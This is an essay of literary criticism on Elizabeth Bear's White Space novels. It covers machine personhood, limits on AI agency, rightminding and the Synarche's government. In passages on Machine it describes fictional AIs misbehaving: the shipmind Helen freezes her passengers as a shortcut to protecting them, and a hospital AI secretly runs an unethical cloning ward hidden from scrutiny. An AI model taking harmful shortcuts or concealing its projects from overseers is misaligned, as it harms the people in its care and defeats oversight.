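# Elizabeth Bear's White Space novels: ship AIs and machine personhood in the Synarche

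## The novels and the society they imagine

*Ancestral Night* (2019) and *Machine* (2020) are space operas by the American writer Elizabeth Bear and the first two novels of her White Space series. Both take place in the far future under the Synarche, a government and society whose citizens include humans, many alien species and artificial minds. The AIs are worth discussing because the Synarche's rules for them are in tension. In the opening chapter of *Ancestral Night*, the narrator, Haimey Dz, explains that nobody in civilised space can own a sentience, but that artificial personalities have deliberate limits on their power to direct themselves.

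Elizabeth Bear has written dozens of novels and more than a hundred short stories, and has won Hugo, Sturgeon, Locus and Astounding awards. She also speaks on futurism to audiences that have included Google, MIT and the White House.

The White Space books share a universe and a few characters, but Bear told Barnes & Noble in *Elizabeth Bear Answers 6 Questions About Her Return to Sci-Fi* that each should stand alone. The third, *The Folded Sky*, came out in June 2025, as Bear (2025) announced in *Book Launch Week Means You Hear From Me Often*.

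### The two stories

Haimey is an engineer who runs a small salvage tug with two partners. Connla Kurucz is the pilot, and Singer is the shipmind, the sentient AI that operates the ship and lives in its computers. Their trade depends on the white drive, which folds space around a ship so that it can travel faster than light. When a drive stalls halfway, the ship is stuck in the fold and leaves a scar in space-time. Salvagers enter through the scar and bring out whatever they can.

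At one such scar, the crew finds the mutilated corpse of an Ativahika, a member of a space-dwelling species that grows up to ten kilometres long and that most people accept as sapient. Haimey leaves the site with an alien parasite in her skin that lets her sense and manipulate gravity. Human pirates soon give chase. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary of *Ancestral Night*, they want a secret that she does not know she carries, because she has suppressed part of her past. She is eventually cut off from Connla and Singer and left alone on an ancient alien ship with the pirate Zanya Farweather. The two women hunt each other through the ship and argue about what people owe to their society. Mandelo (2019), in *Folded Spaces*, reads them as two opposed value systems, one serving the group and the other the self. Saga Press published the novel in the United States on 5 March 2019.

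*Machine* followed in October 2020 with a new narrator. Dr Brookllyn Jens once served in the Judiciary, the Synarche's legal arm, and now jumps out of spaceships to reach casualties. She has chronic pain and relies on a powered exoskeleton. Her ambulance ship is the Synarche Medical Vessel *I Race To Seek the Living*; the crew calls both the ship and its shipmind Sally. Sally works out of Core General, an enormous hospital station for many species.

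In the first chapter, which Fantasy Book Cafe (2020) reprinted, Sally's crew answers a distress call from *Big Rock Candy Mountain*, a ship that left Earth about six hundred years earlier, before anyone had a white drive. A modern Synarche vessel is docked to its hull and does not reply. According to *Liz Bourke Reviews Machine by Elizabeth Bear* (Bourke, 2020), the rescuers find passengers in improvised cryogenic pods, a modern crew in something like hibernation, and an emotionally unstable shipmind called Helen. Jens helps bring some of them back to Core General, where a virus infects the hospital's AIs and sabotage endangers patients. Her years in the Judiciary make her the natural person to investigate.

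### How the Synarche works

Humans came late to the Synarche. According to Campbell (2022), in *Review of Machine*, they met it only after they had wrecked Earth's ecology and their own civilisation and then learned to work together. Bear calls the Synarche's other species, and their members, systers. Some systers breathe methane in extreme cold, and others need the heat of a planet like Venus. Citizens are called synizens, whether they are humans, systers or AIs.

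The Synarche has "enough to go around if you are good to each other", according to Kara.Reviews' review of *Ancestral Night*. On the prosperous worlds near the galaxy's core, people live well without having to justify what they use. Haimey has chosen the rim, where she must. Every voyage of the tug uses resources that the Synarche expects the crew to return, preferably with more besides, and only a good wreck will let them do so. Their last two claims came up empty, and food is running short.

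They hope to find a lost passenger ship. Shipping lines, cargo owners and passengers' families reward the finder with "resource allocation validations", the nearest thing to money in the chapter. A ship full of old data would be better still. Stolen art might get some of what they owe forgiven. Smugglers deal only in art and illegal goods, because everything else is so easy to make or ship that nobody gains by dodging customs. Haimey's daydreams of wealth include buying Singer out of copyright, so that he would own his own code.

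According to PopMatters' *Sci-fi/Fantasy Writer Elizabeth Bear on Diversity, Mental Health, and Queers in Space* (2020), citizens also owe a limited amount of compulsory public service in exchange for a universal basic income, and AIs help to keep the accounts. Ambitious people can still enrich themselves, under regulation. When Haimey wonders who may one day hear her log, she pictures a court panel of a judge, a couple of AIs, and some systers whose names have come up in that year's service lottery. She mentions the AIs in passing, because in her world it is ordinary for artificial minds to sit in judgement on a human.

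The PopMatters profile also says the Synarche has no military and no police, though its Judiciary does have officers who investigate and pursue offenders. One of them, Goodlaw Cheeirilaq, resembles a giant praying mantis and appears in both novels. Unlike conventional police, the Judiciary then treats the wrongdoing as maladaptive behaviour and tries to correct the mind that produced it.

The books have no career politicians. When Liz Bourke pointed this out in an interview for Publishers Weekly, Bear chuckled and replied that this was one of the ways in which the book was political. She told PopMatters how government works without them. People who enjoy running governments as a hobby play through large numbers of simulations, and their results are one important input. AI decision engines do the detailed policy work, while other systems look for the worst possible outcome of any proposal.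 Distributed decision-making collects many people's judgements and roughly averages them. Bear acknowledged that all this would need far more computing power than the world had in 2020.

That description is Bear's own, and readers of the novels get it only in pieces. Kirkus Reviews complained that *Ancestral Night* says little about how the Synarche operates. Mandelo noticed the same gap and attributed it to the setting, since most of the action takes place in transit, outside society proper. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews wrote only that the AIs at the Core "appear to set policy". Someone who has read only the first novel therefore cannot tell how much power the AIs hold. In Bear's account they are one voice among several, and some of them exist to find fault with the plans of others.

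### Rightminding, the fox, clades and Freeporters

Government by consensus would be hard with people as they are now, but the Synarche has changed people through rightminding, which adjusts a person's brain chemistry and habits of thought to curb selfish or harmful impulses. Campbell describes it as a mixture of therapy and medication. In the novels' history, it began as an emergency measure. Bear told Locus, in *Elizabeth Bear*, that the "tech bros" abandoned a dying Earth, and that the people who could not afford to leave decided to repair things, starting with themselves. She was thinking of Rebecca Solnit's *A Paradise Built in Hell*, a study of how people come together in disasters, and wondered whether people could put themselves into that state on purpose and stay there after the danger passed.

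Most humans in the Synarche also carry a fox, a computer implanted in the brain. It stores memories more exactly than ordinary memory does, and it lets its owner adjust mood, alertness or pain, which the characters call tuning. People can share these recorded memories. Jens boards *Big Rock Candy Mountain* with half a dozen of them loaded at once, hoping that other people's expertise will help her communicate with ancient humans or methane-breathing systers. Haimey's crew also share sensations directly. She sees through Singer's instruments and can feel Connla's calm across the link.

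The fox also gives AIs access to human brains. Campbell notes that when Jens is very anxious, either Jens or Sally may use it to steady Jens's brain chemistry. Most characters are comfortable letting an AI do this, just as they trust a shipmind with their air supply.

Accounts differ on how freely people accept such treatment. Jens is enthusiastic, telling a horrified man from the generation ship, "Right-minding, appropriately used, makes me more myself." The PopMatters interviewer saw consent as a foundation of the whole society. Campbell, reading the same novel, concluded that rightminding can plainly be coercive and that the Synarche uses it widely to discipline people who damage the community, though he was less sure whether anyone imposes direct changes of brain chemistry in the same way. Jens's qualifier, "appropriately used", is consistent with both readings. Bear acknowledges the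 danger more bluntly than her narrator does, agreeing in Thornton (2020), *Interview with Elizabeth Bear (ANCESTRAL NIGHT)*, that rightminding can serve as a tool of social control or domestic abuse. But she strongly supports the real medicine behind the idea, and regards modern psychiatric drugs as one of the most hopeful technologies of her lifetime.

Haimey distrusts tuning because of her past. She grew up in a clade, a community whose members are engineered to agree with one another. Fantasy Literature's *Ancestral Night by Elizabeth Bear* reports that hers was all-female and that she thinks of it as a cult. After breaking free, she flirted with chemical dependency. Now she tunes reluctantly and, apart from a few permanent corrections, insists on changes that wear off in half a day. Connla, who comes from a planet with stoic ideals, tunes constantly and considers her resistance childish.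 Because Haimey remembers being a contented worker without enough will to argue, she is not entirely comfortable with the limits on the AI Singer's will.

The Freeporters are pirates who live outside the Synarche and reject its rules. Singer jokes that they dislike the word "pirates", and Connla, who survived one of their raids as a child, suggests "freeloaders" instead. Haimey admits some sympathy for people who find the Synarche suffocating, but she objects to "piracy and murder as an economic model". Bear recalls that her working notes for Farweather described gaslighting libertarian space pirates. In *New White Space novel coming Summer 2025*, Bear (2024) describes fanatics among the Freeporters of *The Folded Sky* who believe artificial intelligence is an abomination they must destroy.

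### How Bear came to design it

Bear worked out much of the background in 2013 and 2014, and sold *Ancestral Night* in 2014. Her first version was a sweeping political space opera with many points of view. After the 2016 American election, she told Locus, she felt unable to write the book she had begun. She started again from scratch and focused the story on one woman and her fallible memory. The new version kept the politics and made them more pointed. The long quarrel between Haimey and Farweather somewhat resembles the arguments that Bear told Thornton many Americans had been having "over the family dinner table".

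The Synarche's government grew out of Bear's long-standing irritation with space opera. She complained in several interviews that its writers invent enormous far-future civilisations and then govern them as empires, republics or trading companies. A few writers imagine a society of plenty but, in her view, seldom examine how it works or what its drawbacks are. "Government is a technology," she told PopMatters, and she sees no reason to think people have finished improving it. She told Locus that the governmental structures were the real novum of *Ancestral Night*, using the critics' term for the invented element that sets a science fiction story apart from the known world.

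A few years before the novel appeared, Bear worked on a project for Microsoft, the details of which she may not disclose, that included discussions of distributed government and ways to make government more democratic. She also consulted people who work on futurism and read about decision-making protocols. She told Publishers Weekly that modern democracies still run on political theory from the seventeenth century or earlier, although researchers have since learned a good deal about how groups decide. She thinks chains of command perform badly in a crisis because the people at the top cannot see what is happening, and that better communications do not fix this. She also drew on Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis novels, in which the human taste for hierarchy is dangerous in combination with weapons of mass destruction, and asked what would happen if people simply turned that taste off.

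Sally's crew shows the idea on a small scale. Tsosie commands the ambulance, but Jens is in charge during a rescue, and Rhym, the flight surgeon, takes over if a patient needs an operation. Jens, with her background in the Judiciary, needed time to get used to this arrangement.

For the Synarche, Bear set out to imagine a government that makes life as good as possible for as many beings as possible and leaves them as much personal freedom as it can. It would encourage enterprise and the ownership of ideas without relying on what she calls a neoliberal capitalist model. She did not want to leave this to benevolent machines. She told Thornton that the AIs in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels make many of the decisions on the theory that greater processing power makes them better at it. She worried that an AI with a fixed goal would find a way to reach it, and that it might take shortcuts that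 humans find "unsurvivable or reprehensible".

Bear did not want the design to succeed completely either, since she holds that everybody's utopia is somebody else's dystopia. She rejects the usual description of science fiction as a literature of ideas, and told Publishers Weekly that it is "the literature of testing ideas to destruction", in which the writer puts an idea in a hydraulic press and watches how it shatters. The Synarche's faults are therefore deliberate. Her method required a society worth defending and enough pressure on it to show where it fails.

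In *Ancestral Night* the pressure on the Synarche comes mostly from outside, through Farweather. Mandelo finished that book wanting to see the flaws in the society Haimey was defending, and *Machine* shows them in the way its hospital, Core General, is funded. Before Jens arrived, a crisis had led to cuts in the hospital's funding. To replace the money, the AIs and systers who run the hospital let very rich patients use a private wing, where they can buy a form of immortality that the Synarche's ethics forbid. The money pays for ordinary care, including Jens's own rescue team. Some of those who find this arrangement intolerable conspire to expose it, and they manipulate Jens into helping. Campbell finds it a harder problem that the corruption has helped the hospital treat its patients, while the campaign against it interferes with their treatment.

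## Singer: a citizen whose code is under copyright

The shipmind of Haimey's tug has no official name, but Haimey and Connla call him Singer. The registries list the boat only by a number and a class, salvage tug, because it was considered too minor for anything more. In the opening chapter, which Simon & Schuster offers online, Haimey says that nobody can own Singer, but someone holds a copyright that she would like to buy him out of. She also says that the makers of artificial personalities deliberately limit the personalities' self-direction and agency.

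Haimey mentions these facts in passing, pages apart, and does not try to reconcile them. She plainly regards Singer as a person, but how much freedom he has is much less clear.

### A member of the crew

Singer has a light tenor voice, likes wordplay and coincidences, and is interested in everything from human social dynamics to lasers, tea and porcelain. When Connla asks whether he is awake, he answers that he is more awake than Connla. Most ships are "she", for reasons Haimey considers bigoted, and most of the others have no gender, but Singer likes a male identity. Haimey gathers that he had some other job before he was a tugboat. Lettuce and radishes grow along his walls, and when the distance from the inhabited galaxy unnerves Haimey, she reminds herself that Singer is her home.

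Singer also likes to argue. RogerBW (2020), in *Ancestral Night, Elizabeth Bear*, quotes a scene in which Singer explains that government rests either on force or on the will of the governed, and that nobody can touch it because it exists only when people say it does. Connla replies that nobody can touch consciousness either. Haimey accuses Connla of encouraging Singer and tells him to fly the tug, "so we don't die". Fantasy Literature's reviewer found the political arguments between Connla and Singer rather random. Mandelo, in *Folded Spaces*, liked Singer's debates about coercion and compliance, which concern what individuals give up for the group and why.

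The crew's shared senses give the friendship a physical side. When Haimey dips her fingertips into her console, she perceives the space around the tug through colours, tastes, smells and her sense of balance. Singer also looks after her health. According to garik16 (2019), in *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review*, she has given him moment-to-moment control of her fox and trusts him to lower her stress or prepare her for danger. He seems to use this power sparingly. In the opening chapter, she stays on edge and short of sleep until she talks herself into tuning and takes a nap. She says that Singer nags her about such things, and that whenever she gives in she wonders why she held out.

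Singer, a mind with deliberate limits on its own agency, has been trusted with a good deal of Haimey's. She is at ease with that trust, but the limits on Singer bother her.

### What the copyright might cover

The ban on owning a sentience must at least mean that Haimey and Connla cannot treat Singer as part of their equipment. Haimey describes salvage as her job, then corrects herself and says the job belongs to all three of them. But Singer is also somebody's invention, in a society that Bear designed to encourage the ownership of ideas. Bear does not say in the chapter who holds the copyright on his code or what the holder may do with it.

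If the copyright on Singer's code works like copyright as readers know it, the holder controls copying and adaptation. Copying the code could mean making a second Singer, and adapting it could mean changing who he is. The holder would have more power over Singer than any employer has over a worker, and the ban on ownership would be close to a technicality. On a milder reading, the copyright is only a claim to payment, something like a mortgage on his code.

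The milder reading has some support. According to PopMatters' *‘Ancestral Night’ Is a Sweeping Space Saga for Intelligent Readers*, the ethics of Haimey's time hold that AIs deserve to pursue their own fulfilment like any other sentient being, but must first serve their vessels to work off the resources used to program and build them. If the copyright is security for this debt, buying Singer out would mean paying the rest of it, which would explain why Haimey thinks money could solve the problem. This is an inference, since the reviewer does not mention copyright and Haimey does not mention a debt of Singer's in the opening chapter.

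Haimey objects to the debt itself. Producing and raising a human being also takes resources, and she wonders whether the same argument would apply to humans. Humans owe the Synarche something too, but Haimey took on her share of the tug's debts by choosing the rim over a Core world, while Singer apparently owed his own debt from the moment he existed.

In the online book club thread *Ancestral Night 2* (2022), NeilNjae summed up the Synarche's policy as "mostly-equal rights for machine intelligence" and listed terms of indenture to the state among its criminal penalties. If he is right, humans are indentured only for committing a crime, while AIs start life in roughly that position. Another member, Apocryphal, liked the idea of a shipmind working off its own conception but never got the impression that it was much of a hardship, and suspected that Bear had not fully worked the idea out.

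Singer works beside two humans who are also trying to pay what they owe. His days look much like theirs, and the difference between them would show only if he wanted to stop working.

### Called to govern

Singer has at least one right, or duty, that equipment could not have. An advance reader on NetGalley, which supplies books to reviewers before publication, reports that Singer "gets summoned to a term of civil duty" during the novel. The Synarche appears to fill its government this way as a matter of course. According to Views From Other Planes' *Galactic Issues* (2026), it conscripts representatives for a term because nobody who wants power should have it. NeilNjae describes the same system as sortition, the choice of officials by lot.

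Singer is not a special case. Sevhina (2024) writes in *Machine* that the ambulance's AI in the second novel decides to take one last call before reporting for similar service, which Sevhina compares to American jury duty.

Singer's summons to serve in government is good evidence that AI citizenship is real, since a society that regarded him as a clever tool would not give him a share in governing humans. The Synarche also calls him up just as it does humans, whether or not he would rather be looking for wrecks. If wanting power disqualifies people from holding it, a mind built with limited self-direction might look like an ideal official.

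The copyright makes that last thought less comforting. If the holder could rewrite Singer's code, the holder could rewrite a member of the government. A state that drafts AIs would need a rule against this, which is another reason to suspect that the copyright gives its holder less control than the word suggests. Even so, a citizen can help govern without having any say over how his own mind works.

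### Why Haimey doubts his consent

Haimey says the reasons for limiting artificial personalities will be obvious to anyone who looks into it, but the only one she gives is that there are a great many horror dramas about rogue AIs. Bear's own worry, about the shortcuts an AI might take to reach a fixed goal, is a better reason.

The opening chapter does not make clear what the limits do. Haimey describes Singer as a born problem-solver, as long as someone gives him a problem and some parameters. Yet he has wishes of his own, and when the crew finds the dead Ativahika, he wants to investigate. Haimey thinks the detour is an unnecessary risk, and they carry on towards the wreck they came for. She later says she would have used her veto and turned the ship around if she had known what was coming. Bear leaves open whether Singer also has a veto.

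Haimey's unease comes from her childhood in the clade, where she was "a happy worker". Her contentment did not prove that she consented to her life, because other people had arranged it. If an outsider had asked whether she consented, she would have sincerely said yes.

Haimey now works with Singer, whose makers also decided how much will he should have. He seems happy, and he has never complained about his missing official name or shared an opinion about it. In most people, a lack of complaint would be some evidence of consent, but Haimey cannot accept it as evidence in Singer's case because she would not have complained either.

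She considers and rejects the idea that Singer only imitates a person, though accepting it would let her escape the difficulty. His bantering manner is "just code", she admits, but she is just code too, running on badly improvised hardware. Her language still wavers a little when she says that calculations no unaided human could do need somebody, and then something, like Singer.

Her argument shows that Singer's good humour cannot settle whether he consents, but it does not show that he objects, or that he would want anything different without the limits. He also doesn't sound much like the contented worker she remembers, since he picks a gender, wants to explore, and argues about the basis of political authority.

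Haimey does not ask Singer about any of it. She keeps the worry out of her voice and asks for the range to their objective. Then she pushes the subject out of her mind, a habit she defends as an excellent coping skill.

### Limited AIs, clade members and rightminded humans

The Synarche rightminds its humans, so what it asks of Singer is in some cases comparable to what it asks of everyone. In other cases the comparison is misleading.

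Haimey's everyday tuning has little in common with the limits on Singer. She decides when to do it and how long most of the changes last, and she can turn down a suggested improvement. New York Journal of Books' *Ancestral Night (White Space)* quotes a conversation in which someone tells her she could get her exclusive attraction to women "fixed". She answers that it is who she is and that she likes herself, though she privately calls this a white lie.

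Even voluntary changes can be hard to reverse, because they alter the person who would have to reverse them. In a passage RogerBW quotes, Haimey sets a lock before temporarily switching off part of her judgement, so that she cannot repeat the dose until it has worn off. She explains that hardly anyone who turns off common sense wants it back. Connla takes a similar risk when he turns off his conscience so that worry will not spoil his flying, as garik16 describes.

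Singer has no such choice, because his makers set his limits before he existed. In this he is like a child of the clade, whose elders, according to Fantasy Literature, engineer children for qualities that reduce conflict and make the community easier to manage. Haimey was at least able to leave the clade. Bear does not say in the chapter whether anyone can lift an AI's limits, or whether Singer could remove his own if he owned his code.

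Court-imposed treatment is a closer parallel among adults, and Haimey turns out to have undergone it. She was drawn into a terrorist plot in her early twenties, and Views From Other Planes notes that the authorities then reprogrammed her and that she does not remember everything she did. So when she worries about Singer in the first chapter, she wrongly believes that other people stopped designing her mind after she left the clade.

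At the end of the novel, according to New York Journal of Books, the human pirate Farweather chooses prison over letting a computer regulate her mind. The choice is harsh, but the Synarche lets her make it and leaves her mind alone. An AI, whose limits are in place before it can do anything wrong, appears to have no comparable choice.

Singer defends the general practice. Fantasy Literature quotes him as saying that programming people "of all sorts" to be more ethical also makes them more ethical about how far such programming should go. He seems to include AIs. The argument is clever but slightly circular, since the people who decide whether the programming has gone too far have already been through it. Singer could fairly reply that Haimey's clade, which had no such scruples, programmed its members to agree, whereas an ethical person sometimes has to object. His argument then depends on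 the Synarche being able to tell these two kinds of programming apart.

### Farweather's case for freedom

Farweather thinks the whole system is rotten. Alone with Haimey on the alien ship, she argues that lazy people exploit the Synarche's generosity and that feelings produced by chemical adjustment aren't real. She calls Haimey's clade reactionary even by pirate standards and accuses it of brainwashing cloned children into obedience. Haimey largely agrees about the brainwashing.

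In an exchange that PopMatters quotes, she says that Haimey finds much of her worth in serving other people's needs, and asks her, "Who serves yours?" Haimey replies that what she needs may be to feel valuable to a community. She adds that rightminding lets her control her feelings herself instead of leaving them to "a whole bunch of very messy evolution".

The second reply is stronger, because nobody chooses an unadjusted mind either, although Farweather treats such a mind as the free one. The first reply has a weakness that Haimey ought to recognise: a happy worker in the clade could have said the same thing, and so could Singer. Farweather's question is harder to answer for Singer than for Haimey, since other people made him for the work he does.

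Reviewers disagree about whether Farweather or Haimey wins their argument. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews concedes that Farweather has a point and is, in one sense, far freer than Haimey, Connla or Singer. The New York Journal of Books reviewer goes further, calling Farweather the character with the most agency and Haimey, by the end, a servant returning to her programming. The PopMatters reviewer sees Haimey as a confident woman who listens to the pirates, reflects, and decides again that her way of life suits her.

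The novel provides something like a test of this when Haimey spends part of the story with her fox switched off. She is weepy and angry, but her loyalties survive. That counts in her favour, though turning off an implant does not undo an upbringing. NeilNjae points out in *Ancestral Night 2* that she does not yet know about the bombing in her past during the debates. He suggests that her defence of the Synarche might have carried more weight if she had recovered those memories first and still stood by it.

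Bear told Locus that she thinks of the book as "having an argument with itself about social control versus personal control". She told Thornton that she did not want to write about good guys and bad guys, so much of the conflict in these novels comes from people's different ideas of what freedom means.

Farweather's side has little to offer Singer, however. One NetGalley reader describes the pirates as shunning artificial intelligence, and in the third novel some of them want to destroy it. Farweather would free Haimey from her programming, but Singer consists of programming, so it is not obvious how that kind of freedom could include him.

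When Haimey learns how much of her character other people designed, she wonders whether there is anyone underneath. Another reader on NetGalley explains why her friendship with Singer keeps her from concluding that there isn't. He is also the product of programming, and Haimey has never thought him less of a person for it. If programming made her less real, it would make him less real too, and she is not willing to believe that.

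## Damaged and distrusted AIs in Machine and The Folded Sky

Bear did not want AIs to run the Synarche the way they run Iain M. Banks's Culture, because an AI might take terrible shortcuts to a fixed goal. In October 2020, the month *Machine* came out, she told Thornton that the book explored "a little bit" how badly AI decision-making can go wrong.

The AI in her warning does what somebody asked of it, but most of the dangerous AIs in *Machine* are damaged, because people have tampered with their programming or a virus has infected them. Jens is a doctor, and her first response is to look after them.

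### Helen

Jens and Tsosie board *Big Rock Candy Mountain* hoping for survivors and find a corridor full of what look like building toys. In the chapter at Fantasy Book Cafe, these are brightly coloured pegs and connectors, plated in shimmering metal and joined in a mesh of hexagons. When Jens tries to poke the nearest peg, the whole structure ripples away from her finger.

The builder is the ship's AI, Helen Alloy, who now occupies a golden robot body shaped like a voluptuous woman. Theaker (2024), in *Machine by Elizabeth Bear (Saga Press)*, reads her name as a pun on Helen of Troy. Two Goodreads readers also recognised a reference to a 1938 robot story by Lester del Rey.

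Other people had damaged Helen long before Jens met her. According to Simon & Schuster's summary, her body is inadequate and she has lost much of her memory. Sevhina describes her as eager to please but intellectually stunted, and cut off from her own knowledge banks. RogerBW (2026) writes in *Machine, Elizabeth Bear* that several people may have helped change her programming, and that she developed in ways none of them intended.

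Theaker holds Helen and an insane captain jointly responsible for putting the crew into rickety frozen hibernation. Fantasy Literature adds that she had instructions to build the containers. After the captain died, Helen spent lonely years turning the ship into parts for the intelligent machine that fills its corridors. According to Tzer Island's *Machine by Elizabeth Bear* (2020), the machine's blocks seem to be eating the hull by the time the rescuers arrive. Thousands of people are asleep inside the ship. A fracture in the hull sends some of their pods floating into space, so Jens has little choice but to take them aboard the ambulance.

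Helen's conduct looks very much like the shortcut Bear warned about. If an AI's only goal is to keep her passengers from harm, freezing them all is an efficient solution. A Goodreads reader called carol sums up Helen's defence as "I protected my people by putting them to sleep forever". But Helen did not act alone, and she was not well. John Folk-Williams reports in SciFi Mind's *Machine (White Space 2) by Elizabeth Bear* that she and her ship turn out to carry the meme, the self-spreading program that later attacks the hospital. Her case is therefore weak evidence of what a healthy AI would do with the same instructions.

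Jens decides that she owes Helen a duty of care. This exasperated carol, who thought it absurd to bring an AI who had helped to freeze everyone, and was still cannibalising the ship, anywhere near the ambulance. She stopped reading about a tenth of the way in, when Jens let Sally connect to Helen. Her complaint has some force, because Jens and Tsosie are oddly less careful about software than about microbes. They spray each other's suits before entering the old ship, since microbes separated by six hundred years could kill people on both sides. But this is an objection to poor quarantine, since a doctor can owe care to a dangerous patient and still keep that patient away from everyone else.

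Helen has been guarding the sleepers and, according to Tzer Island, is herself unsure whether she can trust the rescuers with them. Given what other people have done to her, this may be one of her more reasonable judgements.

Jens is scathing about the engineers who designed Helen's body, but Theaker noticed how often Jens also describes its curves and the way they squash against things. He concluded that the book "has its cheesecake and eats it". Peter Tillman, on Goodreads, thought Bear was making fun of teenage boys who loved such stories, as he once did. Both can be right, but the joke depends on the reader looking at Helen much as her makers did, while Jens insists that she is a person.

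### Sally

Jens trusts Sally, but with some reserve. In a conversation that carol quotes, Tsosie points out that Jens trusts the shipmind with her life. Jens replies that she can decide to take a risk on Sally or on him, and adds, "But I know it's a risk." She has heard other people say they believe somebody would never hurt them, but she has never believed that of anyone herself.

The first chapter shows how much Jens is risking. Sally holds her position beside a huge, wobbling wheel and gives Jens the measurements she needs to land on it. Jens also relies on Sally's library to find out whether ships from that era had AIs. She announces each step aloud, even when Sally already knows it, so that her crewmates can catch anything she forgets. This is a good precaution against human carelessness, but it would help much less if the shipmind were the one forgetting.

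On this mission, Sally begins to lose memories, as Fantasy Literature reports, and cannot explain a series of technical glitches. The crew suspects a rogue AI. Helen is an obvious suspect because she is strange and unstable and has recently been in contact with Sally. On the journey home, however, Jens discovers that someone has sabotaged Sally's programming. Sevhina says this probably happened while the ambulance was still docked at Core General, before the crew had met Helen. The likely saboteur is someone with access to the ship in its home port.

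Jens has a personal reason to worry about this. Sally can adjust Jens's brain chemistry in a crisis, so anyone who can tamper with Sally's code may also be able to affect Jens's brain.

According to Bourke, neither Jens nor the rest of the crew will go on another rescue until someone has investigated the sabotage. Grounding Sally does not settle whether Core General sees her as equipment or as a colleague, because an airline would ground a faulty aircraft for the same reason that a hospital would take a surgeon with memory lapses off the rota. Core General also has doctors for minds like hers, which is better evidence that it sees her as a colleague.

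### The meme in the hospital

Several of those doctors are AIs. garik16 describes AIs who practise medicine on other AIs, and Craig, a Goodreads reader, was intrigued that the medical staff treat artificial minds as individual patients rather than as tools. In a passage another reader quotes, Jens explains that an AI cannot exactly have a psychotic break, but that AIs have their own kinds of "sophipathology", her word for disorders of thought. In one well-documented kind, an AI's subroutines split into separate personalities.

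Soon after the rescuers bring Helen and the frozen passengers to Core General, AIs at the hospital fall ill, including Linden, who runs the station, and an AI doctor. The infection also reaches the administrator, Starlight, an enormous sentient tree whom the human staff call the Administree. In a Goodreads review, Lata reports numerous equipment failures and several deaths.

A power cut is especially dangerous in this hospital because the patients need such different surroundings. The air that keeps one species alive would poison another, and Bourke notes that even the light Jens needs to see by would injure the methane-breathing crew of the ship she found docked to *Big Rock Candy Mountain*. So Linden's illness endangers people who have never dealt with an AI patient, and by the worst of the crisis doctors are trying to save lives in sections without light or power.

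Treating AIs as patients does not make them safe to depend on. The infected AI doctor is like a nurse who catches a disease on the ward, and Linden is responsible for everyone's air while sick. But the medical approach does change how the staff respond. They have to find out what is wrong with Linden and stop it, rather than ask whether Linden has turned against them.

Humans can be infected too. According to SciFi Mind, the meme has hold of Jens in her worst moment. Many readers complained about her long, circular trains of thought. Folk-Williams also finds them exasperating, but thinks they give a good picture of a mind suffering from pain, guilt and infection. She gets free when she stops theorising and hacks back. She depends on machines much as the hospital does, with a computer in her brain and a powered exoskeleton holding her up. What happened to her and to the tree counts against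 reading the outbreak as proof that artificial minds are uniquely unreliable.

### The private ward

Jens's search for the saboteur leads her to a private ward whose rich patients help pay for everyone else's treatment. Nobody will discuss it, including some of the people she trusts most. Readers on Goodreads say the patients are buying cloning to prolong their lives. One of these readers, Bonnie McDaniel, says that an AI ran the project in secret, and calls it "technically not illegal but highly unethical".

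This AI is closer than Helen to the one Bear described to Thornton. McDaniel does not suggest that anyone had damaged it. The money served a very good end, keeping open a hospital that treats all comers, but the Synarche finds the means reprehensible. The decision was not peculiar to machines, however, since in Campbell's account AIs and systers ran the hospital and accepted the bargain together.

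The AI is a culprit here, and Jens responds by arguing with it. According to McDaniel, she tells it that the most important thing in the universe is people's attempts, often unsuccessful, to get near their ideals, and who they are "when nobody is looking". She ranks this above a single objective truth, and even above a hospital whose ideals you love. The speech is rather vague as ethics, but in making it Jens treats the AI as a person rather than as faulty equipment. Her point about who people are when nobody is looking is also a fair one to put to an AI that had kept its project hidden.

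The Synarche's remedy is equally undramatic. RogerBW points out that the wrongdoers broke no law, so the Synarche will change the law to prevent a repetition. He doubts that this would satisfy anyone in a contemporary setting, but it has the merit of applying the same rule to the AI and its organic colleagues.

The people who set out to expose the ward also cause great harm for a good reason. Reviewers mostly leave them unnamed to avoid spoilers, and Campbell says only that those Jens "holds dear" manipulated her into discovering the corruption. They then left her to deal with the consequences. RogerBW lists the ethics of terrorism among the book's subjects, and Folk-Williams writes of trust lost through betrayals with purely altruistic motives. Bourke sees the underlying question as how much restitution people owe when they do harm to achieve some other good. That question applies to the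 conspirators as much as to the managers they wanted to expose.

It is less clear how the conspirators' plot was supposed to work. garik16 read the explanations several times without seeing how everything fitted together, and Theaker found the antagonists' methods bafflingly over-complicated. This uncertainty makes the conspirators harder to judge, because someone who planned a limited act of sabotage and lost control of it is less guilty than someone who meant to disable a hospital's life support.

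The reviewer at Kara.Reviews concludes more simply from the affair that rightminding does not stop people from doing terrible things. A person can be unselfish and still decide that the cause justifies deceiving a friend.

Jens takes the deception especially hard because Core General was the one thing she believed in completely. She had always known that relying on Sally or Tsosie was a risk, but she had not thought of her faith in Core General as one.

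### The Baomind and the pirates

In *The Folded Sky*, nobody knows how to talk to the Baomind, an ancient artificial intelligence. The narrator, Dr Sunyata Song, is an archinformist, a historian who restores and interprets old data, and she travels halfway across the galaxy to study it. Bear (2025), in *And today is UK book launch day for THE FOLDED SKY!*, describes the Baomind as the size of a stellar system. The publisher's page, Simon & Schuster's *The Folded Sky*, describes it as both moon-sized and as vast as a stellar system. A vanished species called the Koregoi built the Baomind, which consists of sentient tiles, or tesserae, linked in a sphere around a dying red giant that could explode at any time.

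According to Salon Futura's review of *The Folded Sky*, the Baomind communicates only in mathematics and music and is "almost certainly intelligent". The Synarche is trying to save it without waiting for certainty, and Sunya's research is part of an urgent effort to move as many of the tesserae as possible before the star dies. Jens followed a similar rule outside *Big Rock Candy Mountain*, where she had to proceed as if there were people alive inside until she had proved otherwise. Applied to an unfamiliar AI, the rule means rescuing it before settling what sort of mind it has.

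The Baomind helps the humans before they understand it. In *The Folded Sky (White Space Book 3) by Elizabeth Bear*, Folk-Williams describes how some of the tesserae blow up a pirate vessel during an attack on Sunya's ship. Later one of them, a flat, shiny creature called Kell, comes aboard the research station and helps Sunya work out what the music means. So well before she can ask the Baomind anything, she has equally good reasons to think it friendly and to think it dangerous.

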